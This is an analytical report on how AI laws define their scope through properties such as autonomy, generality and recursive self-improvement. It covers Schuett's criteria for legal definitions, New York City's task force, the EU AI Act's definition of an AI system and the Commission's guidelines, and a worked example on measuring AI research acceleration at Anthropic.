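# Defining the scope of an AI law by disputed properties such as autonomy, generality or consciousness

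## What a scope clause does and why AI laws use capabilities in it

The scope clause of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) determines which systems and firms the law covers. The choice of criteria matters because a firm outside the clause has no duties under the law. Drafters can use ordinary facts, such as what a company sells or how many customers it has, but many have instead used properties of the AI system itself, such as whether it acts autonomously, serves a general purpose, surpasses human intelligence or can feel anything. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive law on AI, relies on autonomy and generality, and some bills in the United States have relied on superintelligence or sentience. Experts disagree about what several of these terms mean, and nobody has a test for some of the properties.

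### The clause and the definition

A scope clause has the form "this law applies to X". A definition has the form "X means ..." and usually stands elsewhere in the same text. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that legislators should use the term "AI" in a scope clause only if they have a good definition of it, and that they have none. However, a weak definition does not always make the scope clause weak. In a later revision of the paper, he called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act an "empty shell". Two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses, largely determined which systems had to comply, so the weak definition mattered less than critics supposed.

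A complete scope clause settles what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and from when. Lawyers call these the material, personal, territorial and temporal scope. The 2021 draft regulated AI systems and bound their providers and users. It also applied to providers in countries outside the Union if they sold into the Union or if people in the Union used the output of their systems.

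The final Act uses the term "deployer" where the draft used "user". A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system professionally. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the software to rank its own applicants is a deployer. Both can have duties under the Act, but their duties differ.

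A trigger is any fact that brings a system or firm under a duty, and one law can contain several. The AI Act has one trigger for being an AI system, others for high-risk uses, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

A scope clause is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, judged by the law's own aim, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that need it. A safety law that applied to "machines that achieve their goals" would be both. It would cover a chess program, which endangers nobody, but leave out a self-driving car that is dangerous because it fails to achieve its goal, for example by not reliably recognising pedestrians.

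Few scope clauses avoid both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, so drafters may have to choose which error to accept. Weitzel's 2025 Wayne Law Review article, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests leaning towards over-inclusion for autonomous weapons, where a system the law misses could kill people, and towards under-inclusion for telemarketing, where it would make some unwanted calls.

### How developers build it, what people use it for, what it can do

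Schuett sorts the possible triggers for AI systems into technical approaches, applications and capabilities.

A technical trigger depends on how developers built the system. For example, a law might cover programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to rewards. Such a clause is precise because developers can easily tell whether they used the method, but it becomes outdated quickly. Weitzel gives the example of a law on abusive images that names generative adversarial networks, a common way of making synthetic pictures in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used a different technique, diffusion, so the law would not have covered them.

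The amount of computation behind a model is also a fact about how developers built it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in decimal form. Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it each time someone asks it for something. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", a status with extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators are worried about how powerful a model is, and they use training compute as a proxy for that because it is easy to measure.

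Triggers of the second type depend on how a system is used, such as for facial recognition by the police or for selecting employees. Legislators have long written rules of this sort, and Schuett rates them best at excluding harmless systems. However, new uses keep appearing, and some products have no particular use. A general-purpose AI model, as the AI Act defines it, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and its developer often cannot say at release what customers will do with it.

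The remaining option is to define the law's scope by what a system can do. Schuett's examples include the ability to manipulate physical objects and to make decisions without human involvement. This report uses "capability trigger" broadly, for any condition based on what a system can do or what it is, so the term covers clauses about conscious machines as well as autonomous ones.

### Why legislators reach for capabilities

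AI laws use capabilities to define their scope partly because a system's capabilities seem to indicate how dangerous it is. Legislators want to regulate AI because it is powerful, as Weitzel points out, and a clause about capabilities addresses that concern directly. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. Their developers may have built them in the same way, and shops may sell both as assistants, but only the second can empty its owner's bank account.

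Laws also use capabilities because definitions based on them can last. Schuett judges that, of his three categories, only capabilities can clearly accommodate technical progress. The argument is stronger for systems that do not exist yet, such as artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). Nobody writing about such a system could be sure which technique would produce it, and a list of applications makes little sense for a machine that would be good at nearly everything, which leaves capabilities as the way to define it.

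Both attractions are weaker than they seem. Schuett himself points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects but do not pose the same level of risk. Systems with very limited capabilities can also do damage. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives the example of the algorithm that British regulators used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams. It used decades-old statistical methods, so a clause limited to advanced AI would not have covered it, but it drew the same complaints of bias and opacity as far more complex systems.

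O'Shaughnessy comes close to contradicting Schuett on durability. He warns that definitions based on specific technical abilities go out of date quickly unless drafters aim them at a narrow problem. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording many governments copied, described AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Within a few years programs were producing pictures and prose, which arguably fit none of those categories, and the drafters of the AI Act added "content" to the list.

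The two authors are probably both right, but about different kinds of wording. A US Department of Defense strategy describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. That description will last because it specifies very little. The OECD's list was more specific and became outdated sooner. Schuett rates capability triggers as highly precise, but that rating also depends on which abilities he picked. Whether a machine can move objects is a yes-or-no question, while autonomy and generality come in degrees, and he doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute.

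### New York City's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. By December the council had dropped every disclosure duty and kept only a task force to recommend how the city should oversee "automated decision systems". The resulting law, Local Law 49 of 2018, defined these as computerised implementations of algorithms that agencies or others "used to make or assist in making decisions". The mayor announced the task force in May 2018, and it had eighteen months to report.

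The definition caused problems from the first meetings. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledged in its final report that, read literally, the definition might cover an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula and looks at the total. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it wouldn't miss any relevant system. Others thought it would take in thousands of office tools, making it hard to pick out the systems the council had in mind. The members considered alternatives for many months but didn't agree on any of them.

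*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a critical account of the process by advocates and researchers, reports that the definition took up most of the deliberations through the autumn of 2018 and the following winter. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that the group had not yet agreed on a definition or reviewed any system the city used. A checklist for identifying such systems followed in May, and members disagreed about that too.

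The task force collected more than 400 proposals, eventually reviewed four agency systems and recommended a central office to guide agencies, so O'Shaughnessy overstates how far its ambitions had shrunk when he writes that by the end they were limited to defining which systems should be subject to oversight. The task force did give up on the definition. It instead offered characteristics for ranking systems by priority, including the use of personal information, the complexity of the task and the size of the effect on someone's liberty or finances, and left the future office to turn them into guidelines. Several of these characteristics concern use and consequences rather than what the software can do.

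It is debatable whether the breadth of the definition was really the obstacle. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a member from outside government, who wrote that non-government members had repeatedly defended a broad definition that included spreadsheets, with the context and purpose of use deciding each case. Richardson also describes a city administration that would not give members a list of the systems it ran. People who have not seen the systems will struggle to classify them, and an argument over wording can go on for a long time when only one side has the examples. The definition was difficult to settle, but withholding the list seems to have made it harder.

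### A hundred texts from around the world

Weitzel's article suggests that other jurisdictions share New York's trouble. He searched news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and individual countries for texts that dealt specifically with AI and that governments had enacted or adopted. He collected one hundred laws, regulations, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. He then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, counting "learning" and "adapting", for example, as one element.

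Thirty-two of the hundred texts contained no definition at all. Among the rest, autonomy or decision-making was the most common element.

| Element of the definition | Texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A "system" | 48 |
| A physical basis, such as "machine-based" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Resembling human intelligence or ability | 36 |
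| Pursuing objectives | 33 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A named technique, such as neural networks | 17 |

His most quoted result is that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in a way that would include a dollar-store calculator. The article's abstract uses a sundial as the example instead. His argument rests on words such as "infer", which many texts use and hardly any explain. If inferring means deriving new information from an input, a sundial infers the hour from the angle of the sun. If it means conscious reasoning, the law covers nothing, because there is no evidence that any machine reasons consciously.

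Weitzel's figure of a quarter is better taken as his legal judgement than as a measurement, because the part of the article he cites for it counts the elements of definitions, not how many definitions cover calculators. He does not present his sample as comprehensive, and it includes some bills that legislatures had not passed, including a Canadian one. The obvious reply to this whole line of criticism is that courts regularly deal with vague words, and a judge would be unlikely to fine the maker of a sundial. Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an especially vague term, and that leaving the word to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem. Until the courts decide, firms have to guess whether the law covers them.

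### Three different problems

Complaints that a term is "too vague for a statute" run together difficulties that have different causes.

Experts may disagree about what the property is. Intelligence is the standard example. Weitzel cites a paper by two AI researchers that gathered seventy-one definitions of it and then proposed another. Two competent witnesses could agree on every fact about a system's behaviour and still disagree about whether the law applies to it.

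People can also agree on what a property means and still have no way to measure it. One leading AI textbook describes a rational agent as one that takes the best action it can expect to find, given what it knows. Schuett objects that in many real settings nobody can work out beforehand which action that is, so an inspector who fully accepts the definition still cannot apply it.

People can define and check other properties, but the regulated party can easily change them. Weitzel notes in a footnote that a developer facing a clear autonomy rule could have its system issue a recommendation with extreme confidence instead of making a decision. The average user would approve it without much thought, so the system would have as much influence as before but the firm would fall outside the clause. This is avoidance, which means changing a system, its description or its paperwork so that a law does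 not apply.

The remedies also differ. A legislature can end a disagreement about meaning by choosing one definition and accepting the objections. An inspector who has no test for the property still needs better science or a proxy. A clear definition and a reliable test may even make avoidance easier, because a firm can then see exactly how little it has to change.

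## How to test whether a property can decide coverage

Drafters can check a property such as autonomy against the standards that the law already sets for definitions before putting it into a scope clause. Schuett found no complete list of these standards, so he compiled one from EU and US law. He then graded existing definitions of "AI" against it, as well as clauses about what a system can do.

| Requirement | Legal source | Do definitions of "AI" meet it? | Do capabilities meet it? |
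|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | No | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | No | No |
| Precise | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | No | Yes |
| Understandable | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | Debatable | Yes |
| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Debatable | Yes |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Yes | Yes |

A definition is practicable if people can decide a case with little effort, using information they would normally have, and flexible if it still works as technology advances. Schuett grades definitions with yes or no for convenience and calls the grades subjective.

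### What the law requires

The principle of proportionality in the Treaty on European Union forbids the Union to do more than its objectives require. An over-inclusive clause in an EU law may therefore be open to legal challenge, as well as burdening the firms it covers.

Schuett cites the EU Court of Justice's 2009 *Heinrich* judgment for the principle of legal certainty. Staff at Vienna airport had stopped a passenger for carrying tennis rackets in his hand luggage, relying on a list of banned items that the EU had never published. The court held that the unpublished list could not bind him, because people must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are.

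The American counterpart is the vagueness doctrine. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Employers there paid a range of wages, so no single current rate existed. The court held that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. American judges apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal penalties, so a civil AI law with one vague term would probably survive.

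Practicability and flexibility have no such force behind them. A clause that lacks them is badly drafted but usually valid.

### Schuett's verdicts

Definitions of "AI" are weakest on precision. Many rely on the disputed concept of intelligence, and others replace it with "goal", which is no easier to define. The Turing test, in which an evaluator converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, would at least give a result, but no court could run one in every case that depended on the definition of "AI".

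Yes-or-no capabilities do better, but they are over- and under-inclusive on their own, so Schuett recommends combining them with other elements. His sample clause covers facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained on labelled examples (supervised learning). Each condition added with "and" narrows the law's coverage, which reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion.

Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough, and legislators have done little to resolve that doubt. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that only five of the twenty binding instruments in its sample define general-purpose AI, and that few of the definitions it collected, binding or not, capture generality.

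### Three more questions

Schuett expected his list to be incomplete. The three questions below are additions to it and should not be attributed to him.

**Is there an agreed measurement?** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to firms above it. Such a rule works only if two competent inspectors would get roughly the same measurement. Schuett's precision requirement comes close to this but is mostly about wording. The phrase "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" is clear, but two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it meets that description.

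**Can the firm tell whether its system has the property before its duties begin?** Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue can be exempt from keeping certain records, and an owner can look that figure up in the accounts. But a duty to test a model before release cannot depend on an ability that users discover six months afterwards.

**Can the developer change whether the system qualifies without changing its risk?** A clear autonomy rule could get Schuett's highest rating for precision and still fail this test, because a firm can avoid the rule by having its system recommend decisions instead of making them, even if the risk stays the same.

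To use the nine questions, a drafter should write the full clause and pick some real systems, including a few that the law should not cover. An extra condition can narrow a clause that covers too much, but it can't fix one that relies on a property nobody can measure.

### A worked example: recursive self-improvement

Schuett gave up on generality and suggested that legislators instead define abilities that might lead to it. His example was recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The machines in question were hypothetical when he wrote, but in 2026 AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so the definition can now be tested on a real case.

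Read literally, the definition covers a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It may not cover Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Claude writes code and runs experiments that go into the next Claude, but the next Claude is a separate model, and Anthropic's staff still decide what to build. The case that worried Schuett depends on whether "its own performance" includes a successor's, which the definition leaves unclear.

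A drafter could look at the company instead, and cover any developer whose AI is greatly speeding up its AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary safety rules, carefully defines a threshold of this kind. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

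**Measurement.** Readers of an earlier version pointed out that "double" could refer to progress in capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic rewrote the passage to specify capabilities.

The two readings give very different numbers. In the policy's own example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that overall rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

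In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extends the calculation to researchers' labour. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, but wrote this in a personal capacity. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that the true figure is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, although METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at the company for its small sample and its framing. The same speed-up can therefore count as a factor of two, three or ten. A law that applied once AI had doubled researchers' output would take effect much earlier than one that set the same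 threshold for capabilities.

Estimates can vary even after the drafter has chosen a quantity. After spending eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

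An inspector cannot tell from a range of 1.1 to 2.9 whether a company has passed a line drawn at 2. An outsider could not easily narrow the range, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Better tests may not be available soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

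Well-informed people gave different answers within a few months:

- In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report called it plausible that the true factor was above 2.
- On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. The private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.
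- On 6 November Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.
- On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called this judgement uncertain.
- On 10 November Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current ones.

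Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic's last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. This is the difficulty for a drafter, because a clause about models and a clause about developers would have given opposite results in the same week.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Benchmark scores arrive late because the research behind a model is done before the model exists. The words "or expect" in the policy mean that the company need not wait for the scores.

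They also make the trigger depend on a forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and METR lists forecasts among the material it could not publish. A forecast can work as a trigger in a voluntary policy, where the company judges itself, and Anthropic did decide that it had met the threshold. Under a statute, an agency would have to either prove what a firm expected, using the firm's confidential forecasts, or take the firm's word for it. A firm could then avoid coverage by forecasting less acceleration.

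A developer can influence the result, which depends partly on which models the analyst counts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a developer controls who sees its internal models. The policy measures the earlier pace over at least three model generations, and the developer decides what counts as a generation. A firm that was hiring and buying chips at the same time could attribute the speed-up to the extra staff and chips. Schuett's shorter definition is even easier to avoid. If an engineer has to approve each change, the firm can argue that the agent is not improving itself, even though the research continues at nearly the same speed.

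Recursive self-improvement does reasonably well on some of Schuett's requirements, because the phrase is understandable and does not depend on any one technique. It does badly on all three added questions, which is a good reason not to let it decide coverage by itself.

### Courts and vague words

Many lawyers would say that this asks too much of a definition. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day without measuring care. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that nobody has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that legal definitions meant to cover one thing have already covered others. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they would have judges do it case by case, using six functional criteria. If there must be definitions, they want regulators to write them and keep them short-term.

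The dispute belongs to an old debate about rules and standards. "Do not exceed 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. The legislature does this in advance for a rule, while a court does it afterwards for a standard. Rules take more work to write but are easier to predict and apply, so a rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and their technology changes every year. Kaplow's reasoning therefore seems to favour standards here, which makes the objection stronger than Schuett allows.

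Schuett replies that leaving the definition to courts would only pass the problem to them, but he concedes that judges may be better placed to solve it. He attributes the disagreement to legal tradition, since scholars from civil-law countries, like him, tend to prefer definitions in statutes. His reply does not settle the matter, because if judges might define the term better, leaving it to them is not a defect.

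Vagueness is harder to deal with in a scope clause than in a duty. A driver who is unsure what reasonable care requires still knows that the duty applies, and can slow down to be safe. A firm that is unsure whether a law applies has no such middle course, because it must decide by the deadline whether to register, file its reports and hire an auditor. A large developer may comply just in case, but a small one that did so would bear the full cost of a law that was perhaps never meant for it. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have governed "high-impact systems" but left the definition to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites this gap among the reasons the bill stalled and failed.

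The distinction has limits. The Oklahoma wage law imposed a vague duty, and the Supreme Court struck it down anyway. Vague scope clauses can also last. American securities law applies to "investment contracts", and since *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946) courts have identified those by a loose test of whether people invest money in the hope of profiting from other people's efforts. Sellers have to judge whether they are covered before they sell. This more or less works because courts have heard many cases and can examine the terms of each sale. A clause about recursive self-improvement would produce few cases. The companies would hold the evidence, and a ruling might come too late, after several newer models had been built.

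A legislature concerned about self-improvement could address it in the duties the law imposes rather than in the test for who is covered. The law would cover developers based on a plainer fact, such as their size, and require them to take reasonable care to notice when AI is accelerating their research and to report it. A court could then examine what a developer did with the evidence it had, which is the kind of question courts already handle. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might trigger less demanding safeguards.

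## Autonomy in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

Most of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems, and Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its autonomy. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, did not include autonomy in its definition. Negotiators added it during nearly three years of talks, and the condition excludes very little under the Commission's current interpretation.

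### From a list of techniques to a list of properties

The Commission first proposed to define an AI system by how developers had built it. The system had to be software developed with a technique listed in Annex I and able to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, in which a program learns from data; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply knowledge taken from human specialists; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

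Critics focused on the last group. In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2022) pointed out that the proposal would classify any software that computes a mean as AI, because computing a mean is a statistical procedure. He thought the definition covered almost all existing and future software.

*The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces the dispute that followed. Companies and trade associations, including Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope, told the Commission that the definition was too wide. Supporters of a narrower text wanted to spare makers of ordinary software the cost of compliance, estimated at about €5,000 to €400,000. In March 2022, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed dropping logic- and knowledge-based systems as well. Those who wanted to limit the definition to machine learning argued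 that only learned systems are truly opaque and unpredictable. Others replied that expert systems can be dangerous precisely because their plausible explanations may persuade people to follow bad advice.

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, wanted a wider law about automated decision-making in general, and some scholars suggested calling it a "Software Act". They argued that the harm a program does depends on what it is used for, whatever technique it uses. A list of techniques would also encourage developers to switch to unlisted ones.

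The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the annex in November 2022. The Council's definition required "elements of autonomy" and introduced the verb "infers", but it still named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The deleted statistical methods reappeared in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties. There the Council listed logistic regression, a statistical formula that lenders have used for decades, as a machine learning method.

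Parliament removed the techniques from the definition altogether in June 2023. It closely followed the OECD's 2019 wording, including "varying levels of autonomy", because it wanted a definition that other countries would accept. Its version didn't mention inference, so autonomy was the only condition that could have separated AI from ordinary software. Trincado Castán considers "autonomy" about as hard to define as "intelligence".

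In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. It added inference and put autonomy in a separate sentence on how AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU's negotiators reached agreement a month later and adopted most of the new wording, but they kept autonomy inside the definition. A description of how AI systems differ from one another therefore became part of the test for whether something is an AI system, which helps explain why the wording on autonomy is so awkward to apply.

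### The seven elements

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The European Commission published this interpretation in February 2025 and formally adopted it that July.

| Wording of Article 3(1) | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems |
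| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional: the system may go on learning while in use |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers wrote into the system, or that one can deduce from its behaviour |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built it with machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based approach |
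| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects, data or other software |

Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission concludes that this excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A program that needs a person to enter data still counts as autonomous if it then produces an output by itself. On that reading, most software is autonomous. *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters republished by Conventus Law, gives the example of Microsoft Word, which runs without continuing intervention from Microsoft. The calculator that Weitzel worried about would arguably count too, because the user presses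 the keys but the calculator works out the answer.

"Varying levels" adds almost nothing to this minimum. Article 3(1) accepts any level of autonomy above zero, though a law could instead require a high level or set different duties for different levels. The guidelines at one point require "some reasonable degree" of independence without specifying how much is reasonable. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, "varying levels" covers both an AI agent that asks for confirmation before every action and one that never asks. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often using other software.) *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the autonomy of agents is not a level or a slider. That would be a serious problem for a law that required a specific level of autonomy, but it matters less here because nobody has to place a system on a scale to decide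 whether the Act covers it.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) offers two ways to understand the autonomy condition, and under both it adds nothing to the definition. If autonomy means automation, ordinary software has it. The guidelines also suggest a stricter meaning when they describe an autonomous system's output as one that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". That is closer to a sense used in computer science, where an autonomous system relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer knew. But a system that is autonomous in this sense also infers, which the definition already requires.

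Adaptiveness cannot exclude any system either, because under the definition a system "may" have it but need not. Making it optional is sensible, because a definition that required learning after deployment would miss a spam filter that was trained on labelled emails and then frozen. Developers could also easily avoid such a definition by switching the learning off. Linklaters asks whether adaptiveness still counts as evidence that something is an AI system, which the guidelines leave open.

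The word "infers" must therefore separate AI systems from other software. Recital 12 uses it for both the process of obtaining outputs, which happens while people use the system, and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which mostly concerns how developers built it. Nearly all software turns inputs into outputs, so only the second meaning can distinguish AI. The recital adds that the definition should not cover systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", and it names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. This in effect brings back two of the three groups in the old annex, but the recital says that the techniques "include" these two, which leaves room for others.

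The line between AI systems and other software is clearest for machine learning. An early expert system for medical diagnosis consists largely of rules that doctors supplied, yet the Commission treats it as AI because it reasons from those rules to a conclusion. Linklaters replies that some expert systems are just fixed sets of rules, and that all computer programs use logic.

### What the Commission excludes

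The guidelines describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition, some of them even though they can infer "in a narrow manner".

| Excluded group | Examples | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation, or predicts traffic so that a satellite can share out bandwidth | They make computation more efficient and do not go beyond "basic data processing" |
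| Basic data processing | A database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet, a dashboard of sales figures | They do not learn, reason or model at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by preset rules | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

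New York's task force would have welcomed the exclusion of spreadsheets. Other exclusions are harder to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines exclude the chess program because it does not learn, but they include expert systems, which do not learn from data either. They also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference. The weather example uses machine learning, and Linklaters suspects that the Commission excluded it because of its purpose rather than its technology.

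Performance is an even odder criterion. The guidelines exclude all systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically rely on machine learning. Read literally, this would exclude a large neural network that predicted no better than an average, so a developer could avoid the Act by building a system that performs badly. The same program might also be covered in one city but not in another, if it beat the average only in the first. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since every example it gives is a program that just calculates an average, but the exclusion as worded is broader than those examples.

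### Logistic regression

Logistic regression tests the definition well because it is simple, old and widely used to make decisions about people. A lender can use it to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The formula multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant, to give a total z. It then turns z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

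A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of −2 gives about 12%. The lender's staff choose the formula, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the records of past borrowers.

The Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, so a regression model used for this purpose falls under the high-risk rules only if it counts as an AI system. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Regression could be an example either of what is excluded or of the traditional methods that the excluded systems speed up. According to the same paragraph, the models in question have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing, whereas under recital 12 the capacity to infer is what transcends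 basic data processing.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that the exclusion depends on use. Paragraph 45 distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". On this reading, regression would fall outside the definition when it helps to run an optimisation program, but inside it when it helps to decide who receives public assistance.

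Poretschkin and Naeven show that how a developer does the work could also matter. They built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for things like income and late payments, and both of these used logistic regression to set the points. For the first scorecard, an algorithm divided each variable into bands and another procedure selected the variables. For the second, the researchers did both by hand, using statistical tables. The algorithm divided monthly income into eight bands with boundaries such as 3,332.5, while the researchers used five bands and round numbers. For one measure of past late payments, both methods produced the same groups and almost the same points.

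The two scorecards performed nearly identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the first scorecard would rate the defaulter as riskier 85.17% of the time and the second 85.02%.

To compare them legally, Poretschkin and Naeven rank systems by how much the data determine:

- At level 0, people write all the rules.
- At level 1, data set the numbers in a fixed formula.
- At level 2, data choose among options that people have prepared.
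- At level 3, data build the structure of the model.
- At level 4, data also determine the features that the model uses, as in a neural network.

The hand-made scorecard is at level 1, and the other is at level 3 because an algorithm built its bands. The researchers are confident that levels 3 and 4 count as AI and that level 0 does not, but they are unsure about levels 1 and 2. If paragraph 42 excludes plain regression, the Act covers only the second scorecard, even though the two would rank applicants about equally well.

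In the researchers' framework, merging two of the algorithm's bands changes nothing, but replacing all of its boundaries with human ones "destroys the capability to infer". A bank could therefore escape the definition by paying an analyst to redraw all the bands, and the risk to applicants would stay the same. Trincado Castán expected a definition based on characteristics to stop developers from escaping by switching techniques. It does stop a firm from escaping by picking a method missing from a list, but the firm can still move some of the work from the computer to its staff.

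Both scorecards probably count as AI systems. Fitting weights to past borrowers derives a model from data, which is how recital 12 describes inference, and the ICCL's account explains the contrast between paragraphs 42 and 45. However, a lender who disagrees can quote the Commission in support. Credit agencies had raised the question during the consultation on the guidelines, and Poretschkin and Naeven report that firms and regulators were still unsure afterwards.

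### Judging each system separately

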